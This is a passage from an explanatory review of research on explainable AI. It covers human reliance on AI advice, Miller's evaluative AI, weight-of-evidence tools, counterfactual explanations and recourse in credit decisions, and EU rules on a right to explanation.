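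Explanations may also add little when the AI is already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant, and it could partly reflect practice because the conditions came in that order.

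### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

In most of these experiments, participants had little chance to learn whether following the AI was a good idea. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). The median number of cases was 30. Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback.

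Omitting feedback could matter a great deal for explanations. Someone who sees highlighted words but never learns the right answer can judge the highlighting only by whether it looks sensible. With feedback, they might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on certain words.

When people had explanations but no feedback, average synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that, when people have explanations, synergy is higher with feedback than without it. They found no sign that feedback made a difference without explanations.

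The figure of −0.31 compares the performance of people who had an AI and an explanation with that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. It does not mean that explanations made decisions worse by that amount, since synergy was negative on average in the whole pool.

The evidence for the positive figure is limited to 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. More importantly, none of the papers reported an experiment that varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn or that people already do better. Berger and colleagues added the other characteristics recorded by Vaccaro and colleagues to their analysis, and the direction of the result did not change, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their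 abstract that explanations improve synergy only if feedback lets people find out how reliable the AI is. Supporting that causal claim would require an experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations.

One reason to run such an experiment is that most papers report only average performance over a whole session, which mixes people's early guesses with what they do after they have learned something. Another is that Berger and colleagues, in three studies with data on individual cases, found that participants gradually came to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about its performance.

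Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after completing a task, as preparation for the next one, so the pooled gain of 0.09 doesn't measure what people can learn from explanations. Shymanski and colleagues measured that learning in their pension experiment, where people saw explanations only while practising.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It could let its loan officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, but those would include only applicants it had approved.

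### Whether an explanation has to make the answer checkable

A person doesn't need feedback if the explanation makes a wrong answer obvious. Finding a way through a large maze takes time, but if an AI draws its proposed route, anyone can see at once whether the line crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes the mental effort of doing a task from the effort of checking an explanation, and presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without any device that forces people to think.

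On this view, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the effort of the alternatives. If the task is easy, they can do it themselves and have little use for an explanation. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task, they are tempted to just accept the AI's answer. Explanations are most likely to help when the task is hard and checking is easy. Most explanations in the experiments above did not make checking easy. For example, a reader who sees ten highlighted words in a hotel review still has to work out whether the review is fake.

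Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's prediction. They also think that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method, which would explain why the results have been disappointing.

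For example, an officer at the toy lender who sees the sum behind Anna's score can check the arithmetic in seconds. But the decision depends on whether Anna would repay, and the officer cannot confirm that from the sum.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by the outcome of a decision and judging it by the strategy behind the decision. Suppose a doctor who is right 70% of the time follows an AI that is right 90% of the time. When the AI is wrong, she has overrelied on it judging by the outcome, but her strategy was sensible if nothing in that case could have warned her. The experiments above mostly measure reliance by outcomes, so some of the overreliance they report may have been reasonable.

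Hullman and colleagues argue that an explanation can help by being correlated with the AI's mistakes. They therefore reject the claim that an explanation must make the answer verifiable, which they say would be true only if explanations had to reveal the answer directly.

In an invented example, an AI reads 100 scans and gets 70 right. Heatmaps show that it relied on the patient's tissue in 60 scans, where it was right 54 times, and on a printed label in the margin in the other 40, where it was right 16 times. A doctor working alone would be right 65% of the time in both groups. If she always follows the AI, she gets 70 scans right. If she follows it only when the heatmap highlights tissue and otherwise uses her own judgement, she gets 54 + 0.65 × 40 = 80 right. She can use the heatmaps to recognise when the AI deserves less trust, even though she has not verified any of its predictions.

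The objection succeeds against the strict version of the thesis, but it is less clear how often real explanations work like this. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the heatmap did little to help people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. The doctor in the example also has to know that a highlighted label is a bad sign. She may work this out from her own knowledge, like the students who saw that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves. Otherwise she needs feedback on many cases, or an engineer who has counted the errors. But that engineer could display "right in 40% of cases like this one" beside the prediction, and the doctor would not need the heatmap to decide when to rely on her own judgment.

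## Should a system defend its recommendation or help people weigh the evidence?

In most of the experiments above, the AI gave its answer first and the explanation supported it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this arrangement, often called "recommend and defend", is a large part of the problem. He asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what the person is considering and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most decision support works like Bluster. The poll did not test which approach leads to better decisions.

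### How experts decide

Miller bases his argument on data/frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of expert decision-makers. In this theory, experts use intuition to reach a few likely options and then look for evidence about each one in turn. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

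A recommendation can disrupt this process by supplying the first idea, which people may then fixate on. It also gives them more to judge. A doctor, for example, has to decide whether the system's reasoning is sound as well as what is wrong with the patient, and the usual explanation addresses only the system's reasoning.

Miller recommended contrastive explanations in his review of the social science, but he now calls them persuasion. A system that answers "why A rather than B?" gives reasons for A and against B, but it leaves out the reasons for B and doesn't compare B with C.

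Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, in which the user chooses hypotheses and the system gives evidence for and against each, however likely it is. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. It would be a poor fit for a lender that scores thousands of applications a week, and he accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions on that scale.

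### Diagnosing a skin lesion

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. A consultation could go as follows:

1. The doctor enters a magnified photograph of the lesion and details such as where it is on the body.
2. The tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three likely ones: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.
3. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma.
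4. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, its colour fits, it has scarring and it sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (it is asymmetric, it itches and its colour has recently changed).
5. The doctor looks at the evidence for melanoma in the same way, adds what she knows herself, and decides.

The tool still gives advice in the second step. If it fails to highlight the correct diagnosis, the doctor may never look at the evidence for it.

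Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a working tool for the same seven diagnoses, without the shortlist. It finds visual features in the photograph, such as irregular pigmentation, and shows how strongly each one supports or opposes the diagnosis the user picks. One version finds features that nobody has named, labels them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8" and shows example images, so the doctor has to work out what the examples have in common. The best versions classified 140 test images about as well as the ordinary neural networks they were based on, but the researchers did not test the tool with doctors.

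### Weight of evidence

The numbers in that tool come from a method called weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good developed and Alvarez Melis and colleagues adapted for explaining models. The weight of a finding e for a hypothesis h is

weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

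The formula follows from Bayes' rule, where each finding multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by the ratio in brackets. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a tool can show each finding as a bar and add up the bars.

Suppose a quarter of a clinic's patients have a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. A patient has two relevant findings. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

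| | Probability if ill | Probability if not ill | Ratio | Weight | Odds afterwards | Matching patients out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | | | | | 1 to 3 | 100 ill, 300 not |
| First finding | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +1.58 | 1 to 1 | 60 ill, 60 not |
| Second finding | 0.3 | 0.6 | ½ | −1 | 1 to 2 | 18 ill, 36 not |

The posterior odds are 1 to 2, a probability of one third. This matches the last column, where 18 of the 54 patients with both findings are ill.

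The two weights add up to +0.58, so the findings together make the disease more likely, but the patient probably still doesn't have it because the disease is rare. A doctor who saw only the two bars could easily conclude that the patient has it. A tool for rare diseases therefore needs to show the prior odds as well.

Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the patient is ill. If a second test only restated the first finding, the sum would count that finding twice and raise the odds to 3 to 1, even though the doctor had learned nothing new.

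The weight of evidence compares h with "not h", which acts much like the foil in a why-question. Suppose the patients without the disease have either disease B or disease C, and the first finding is as common in B as in the disease under consideration but never occurs in C. Its weight could still be +1.58 because it rules out C, but it would not help the doctor distinguish the disease from B. Miller suggests that tools could also show the evidence for one hypothesis against another that the user names.

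In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the simple sum with a network of arguments. In their example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments, and a doctor can dispute any argument or its weight. The network then ranks the treatments. Yin and colleagues say the ranking is not a decision, but Miller warned in a 2023 paper that people may fixate on the most probable option in a list just as they do on a recommendation.

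### A trial with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as location and age. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second saw the same weights but not the prediction they belonged to. The third, the evaluative AI group, saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

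| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's confidence in their answer (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if wrong). The evaluative AI group did significantly better than the other two and took no longer. However, someone who stated 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, so even the best group was poor at knowing when it was right. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the evidence was better than no help.

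The second and third groups agreed with wrong predictions about equally often, so hiding the prediction seems to account for nearly all of the fall in overreliance. Evidence about every price mainly helped people when the model was correct, as they disagreed with it in 24% of those cases instead of 41%.

The balance also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with recommendations, evidence for all three prices made people 21 percentage points less likely to agree with a wrong prediction and 7 points less likely to agree with a right one. At the same rates of agreement, people would get more answers right with recommendations if the model were right more than 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had picked the correct price.

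Le and colleagues then asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. The evaluative AI group referred to the evidence more often than the other groups for 10 of the 12 houses, and some participants noticed that two prices had equally strong support. But for one expensive house, all the model's evidence favoured a medium price, and much of it counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, which shows that weighing evidence doesn't protect people when the model's evidence is wrong.

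### Evidence on request

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the part of Miller's proposal that gives users control over what they look at. The 375 participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The evaluative AI group had two buttons, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The evidence came from SHAP scores, presented as charts and text.

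| What participants saw | Number of people | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, although 57 of the 91 opened both lists for all four people. Their later descriptions of their decisions are stronger evidence of superficial engagement. They mentioned 1.6 personal characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI, which may mean that they left some of the thinking to the system.

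Le and colleagues' participants saw some evidence without having to ask for it, so the buttons might explain the different results. Comparing the third and fifth rows is the most direct test of this. People scored better when the evidence was on the screen from the start than when it was behind buttons (0.185 against 0.230), but the experiment found no significant overall difference, so this is only a hint. People who saw the evidence by default also did no better than people who saw only a recommendation, so showing evidence by default can't fully explain the different results.

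The number of options may matter more. With only two, any evidence that someone earns more than the median is equally evidence against the opposite answer, so the two lists contained nothing that an ordinary SHAP explanation would leave out. With three house prices, evidence about each could show that two of them had similar support. The models also differed in accuracy. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment (75%), close to the 76% accuracy at which the house-price figures predict a tie. Settling the question would require an experiment that varied these factors separately.

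### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Imagine 100 cases, half of which contain a match that an analyst has to find. A cautious analyst finds 30 of the 50 matches and reports 5 false ones. A less cautious one finds 45 and reports 20 false ones. Both are right 75 times. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the cases apart, which is the same for both analysts, from the amount of evidence each requires before reporting a match. The second quantity is the criterion:

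c = −½ [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate) ]

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The cautious analyst has a criterion of about +0.5 and the other about −0.5.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure with 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether people had no AI, a recommendation, or evidence to explore without a recommendation. But compared with no AI, recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with explanations. When people with a recommendation could also explore alternatives, the criterion was still 0.21 lower. For people who explored evidence without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. This group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with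 28.9 for recommendations alone.

Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias, which in their example might lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. But the baseline criterion in their statistical model was +1.16, which is very cautious, so recommendations moved people towards neutral. That shift could be an improvement in screening for a dangerous disease, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

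### Making people think before they see advice

A less radical remedy is cognitive forcing, which keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, which they could then change. The task was to find the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

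| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but didn't make people more accurate overall. The first two rows imply that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so they followed less of its good advice as well as less of its bad advice, as in the house-price trial. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion.

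The drawbacks for users were smaller than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly lower, but neither difference was significant. Participants did not find the task harder.

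Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether cognitive forcing mostly helps people who enjoy difficult thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at the whole task, which meant finding the ingredient to replace and choosing a substitute. But they and the other participants improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the evidence that forcing helps them more is mixed.

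Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, since the explanation still covers just one option. He concedes that evaluative AI takes more effort to use than a recommendation does, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Checking an AI's prediction in a clinic

Experts with a serious decision to make may be more willing to put in that effort. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. To protect the infants, the team showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had formed their own view and decided on further treatment.

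The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP. When they asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say, so the developers showed them risk scores without explanations and watched how they reacted. The second infant worried the clinicians slightly, but the system put the risk at 1%, and one of them asked to see what the model had seen. Later, the developers watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that raised the score.

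For the eighth infant, the system predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. The lead clinician's first thought was, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the case as support for evaluative AI, because the clinicians compared the predictions with their own assessments. But the system gave a single risk score, and its graph didn't list evidence for and against a diagnosis. The case supports the narrower conclusion that experts may prefer being able to check a prediction against what they can see for themselves to being told how the model works.

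The study observed the clinicians' trust but did not test whether the graph made their judgements more accurate. When the system flagged the end of the third infant's video, the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence. They might have found something similar in any clip they watched that closely. Researchers could test this with old videos by flagging clips at random and counting how often clinicians still find a reason for the score.

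## What does a person affected by an automated decision need to be told?

The clinicians in the Norwegian study could replay the video and overrule the system, but Anna has only what the lender tells her. What she needs to be told depends on what she wants to do about the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three aims for someone in her position: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better decision.

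| What Anna wants to do | Her question | What the lender would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | Why did I score 12? | Which facts about her it used, how each one counted, and the threshold of 20 |
| Contest it | Is the refusal mistaken or unfair? | The figures it holds on her, the exact rule, its reasons for the rule, and how other applicants fare |
| Get a better decision | What can I do to get the loan? | A change within her power, and how long the lender will honour it |

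Information that serves one aim can be useless for another. If the lender has recorded a debt that Anna has already repaid, she needs the lender to correct the record, and advice to reduce her debt won't help. If every figure is right and the rule is lawful, a challenge will probably fail, and she needs a plan for qualifying later.

### The nearest change that would have altered the decision

Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations for all three aims. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about her and leaves out the model's internal workings.

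Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Let x be the person's data, f the model and y′ the desired output. The computer looks for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises straying from the person's real data. The computer solves the problem repeatedly with a larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest

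d(x, x′) = Σ over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature varies between people. Dividing by MADₖ makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely.

Anna needs 8 more points. Suppose the deviations are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for years in job.

| Single change that brings Anna to 20 | Distance |
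|---|---|
| 16 more income | 1.6 |
| 8 less debt | 2 |
| 4 more years in the job | 4 |

No combination of changes is nearer than the first row, because income yields 5 points per unit of distance, compared with 4 for debt and 2 for years. The lender would therefore tell Anna that she would have got the loan with an income of 56,000 euros, which is true but would mean a 40% pay rise.

The answer depends on how the lender measures distance. Without the scaling, four more years in the job would be the nearest change. If the lender squared the scaled differences before adding them, the nearest change would combine 8.9 more income, 2.8 less debt and about four more months in the job. Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. With unscaled squared distances, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of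 8.4 instead of 2.7, far outside the range of real grades. With the distance they recommend, the student's earlier average stayed the same and only the entrance exam score changed.

No single measure of distance is right for everyone, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Anna could do more with all three rows of the table than with the first alone.

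### A plan the person can carry out

A counterfactual can require something the person cannot do. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing inputs that she can act on. If a is the change she makes, the problem becomes

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

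A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. It excludes, for example, changes to her age and changes in impossible directions, such as giving up a doctorate. The cost measures how hard each action is for her.

Suppose Anna can raise her income by at most 4 and needs the loan too soon for her years in the job to change. She could repay 8 of her debt, which is a distance of 2 on the same measure as before. The option with the smallest distance is to earn 4 more and repay 6. Its distance is 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, and it brings her score to 0.5 × 44 − 8 + 2 × 3 = 20. Ustun and colleagues call a list of such options a "flipset" and suggest that lenders include one in refusal letters. Anna could then choose to repay 8 if she would rather not ask for a rise.

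The method can also prove that no plan exists. Another applicant, Eva, has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one year in her job, so she scores 12, the same as Anna. Under the same limits, she can gain 2 points from income and 5 from repaying all her debt, which takes her to 19, still too low. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income 16 higher would have been enough, but this counterfactual wouldn't help her because she can't raise her income that much.

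Eva has no recourse even though the formula is completely transparent. Ustun and colleagues stress that transparency does not guarantee recourse, and that the recourse a model offers can be unrealistic, for instance if it requires an income of $1 million from someone who earns $50,000. An auditor should therefore check how hard the plans are to carry out as well as whether they exist. Developers could make recourse more common by dropping features that people can't change, but Ustun and colleagues note that such features may make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate.

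### When the plan fails or works for the wrong reason

Changing one input can change another. Suppose Anna finds a new employer who pays her 56,000 euros. Her years in the job fall to zero, so she scores 0.5 × 56 − 14 = 14 and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their method treats inputs as independent because they think building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be too difficult.

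The lender may also retrain its model before Anna reapplies. Suppose she takes a year to earn 4 more and repay 6. Under the old formula she would now score 22, including 2 points for the extra year. If the new formula gives 0.45 points for each thousand of income instead of 0.5, she scores 0.45 × 44 − 8 + 2 × 4 = 19.8, and the lender turns her down although she did everything it advised. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could keep the old model for her next application, or promise her the loan by contract if she meets the conditions within a fixed period. Either would let Anna rely on the advice, but the lender would bear the risk that the old model is wrong.

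Lenders worry too, because applicants can use advice to game the model. Anna could borrow 8,000 euros from her brother and pay off the debt that the lender can see. Her score would rise to 20, but she would owe as much as before. Wachter and colleagues rightly argue that a limited number of counterfactuals reveals less than full disclosure would, but Anna would need only one to game the model this way.

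An honest applicant can also raise her score without becoming a better borrower. If Anna repays the 8,000 euros from savings, which the formula ignores, she follows the lender's advice exactly but loses the reserve that would have covered a few months without pay. The model can't show whether she is now more likely to repay, because it has learned only statistical associations. A lender should recommend a change only if it has separate grounds to think the change improves repayment. Otherwise it will approve weaker borrowers, lose money and eventually retrain the model, which will upset the plans of later applicants.

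### Reasons without recourse in American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies someone credit to send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says these notices are meant to expose discrimination, let people correct wrong data, and show them how to get credit in future. Lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to score the features and list those that score highest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, recommends listing no more than four.

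Such a list can be faithful and still lead nowhere. Compared with the average approved applicant, Anna's main reason is income, which she can't raise far enough to matter on its own. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse" and propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) contains the feasible changes to feature j alone, along with any changes that follow automatically, such as a person growing older as her account history lengthens. The score is the share of those changes that would lead to approval. If Anna can repay any whole number of thousands from 1 to 14, seven of the fourteen repayments are large enough, so debt scores 0.5. Income and years in the job score 0.

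Cheon and colleagues tested lists of up to four features on three public credit datasets. These are their results for logistic regression, a model based on a weighted sum, as percentages of all refused applicants:

| | heloc (5,842 people) | german (1,000) | givemecredit (120,268) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change leads to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Changing one feature is enough | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
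| Only a combination of changes is enough | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| SHAP's list has a feature that is enough alone | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME's list has a feature that is enough alone | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |

The paper emphasises that 77.3% of SHAP's lists on the heloc data contained no responsive feature. But 59.0% of those refused could not have reversed the decision by changing any single feature, so no list could have named one for them. Among the 41.0% who could, SHAP named a useful feature for just over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth. On the german data, SHAP named no useful feature for anyone whom a single change would have helped. The attribution methods perform badly, but their performance varies widely between datasets, and part of the problem lies in the models.

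When features that nobody can change were removed before making the list, SHAP's figure on the heloc data rose only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Cheon and colleagues construct lists based on responsiveness scores to contain only features that can change the decision on their own.

A notice that names a responsive feature can still mislead if it omits the direction and size of the change needed. Using a more complicated model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who would get a loan only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Someone told only "income" or "credit use" would probably do the wrong thing. These cases also suggest faults in the model, so the first applicant would do better to contest the refusal than to lower their income.

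The score also doesn't account for combinations of changes. Anna's income scores 0, yet her easiest plan includes raising it by 4. Cheon and colleagues would warn people who can only change the outcome by combining changes. For people like Eva, for whom no change works, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators instead. That would spare Eva false hope, but it would also deny her the reasons she needs to contest the decision, which is the only thing she can do.

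### What someone needs to contest a decision

Contestation means challenging a decision as mistaken or unjustified and having it reviewed. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help with this by showing people which data mattered. An applicant who learns that her income was decisive can check that figure first instead of going through thousands of records.

This works only if the error is in a feature that the counterfactual mentions. Suppose Anna owes 6,000 euros but the lender has recorded 14,000. She should have scored 20 and received the loan. The nearest counterfactual concerns her income, which the lender recorded correctly, so she could check the letter, find nothing wrong and give up. To find the mistake, she needs to see the data the lender used.

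Anna may also need the exact rule. Suppose the lender's figure for her debt is correct, but she has worked in the same office for seven years and another company took over her employer three years ago. She scores 12 if "years in job" means years with the present owner, and 20 if it means years in the same post. She can't argue for the second reading until she knows that the lender applied the first.

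Finally, Anna may accept the data and the rule's wording but object to the rule itself. Counting years in the job could disadvantage people who have taken time off to raise children. To make that case, she would need the lender's evidence that years in the job predict repayment, and figures on how often the lender refuses applicants from different groups. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias.

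A counterfactual can nevertheless give a first hint of bias. For the Black students in the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals changed their exam score and also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A recourse calculation would have excluded race because nobody can change it. A lender that sent applicants only feasible plans would hide such evidence, as the bank in Martens and colleagues' example did by not mentioning gender.

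How much an explanation helps also depends on how the decision is reviewed. If a staff member makes a new decision without the model, the reasons for the model's output hardly matter. If staff correct the inputs and rerun the same model, the person can successfully challenge the data but not the rule the model applies to it.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The rules on automated decisions in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deal mainly with contesting those decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention,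 state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions and about their consequences.

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that none of this amounts to a binding right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), that Article 15(1)(h) does give people "a genuine right to an explanation". In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. When she asked how the assessment worked, the credit agency sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good.

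An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose her data, its formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of other scores the same rule produced over a year, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice instead ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from giving this explanation.

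The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Sending Anna only the sentence about earning 56,000 euros would not have helped her discover a wrongly recorded debt, so a lender would serve this purpose better by explaining how the result varies with all three of her inputs.

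Anna can separately demand her personal data. The Court based the right to check the data's accuracy on the opening words of Article 15(1), which grant access to personal data. The explanation is harder to check. The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires it to be faithful, but Anna could not test this without seeing the model or other people's results. A company that considers such information a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

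These duties apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid them by having an employee sign the refusal. The Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, from 2023, limits that tactic for scores that a company buys from an agency. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

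The judgment does not entitle anyone to a plan for obtaining a better decision. The GDPR could change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by people. Under Article 86, when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Anna could rely on Article 86 even if a loan officer had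 refused her after considering her score. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and the Act leaves the GDPR in force, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

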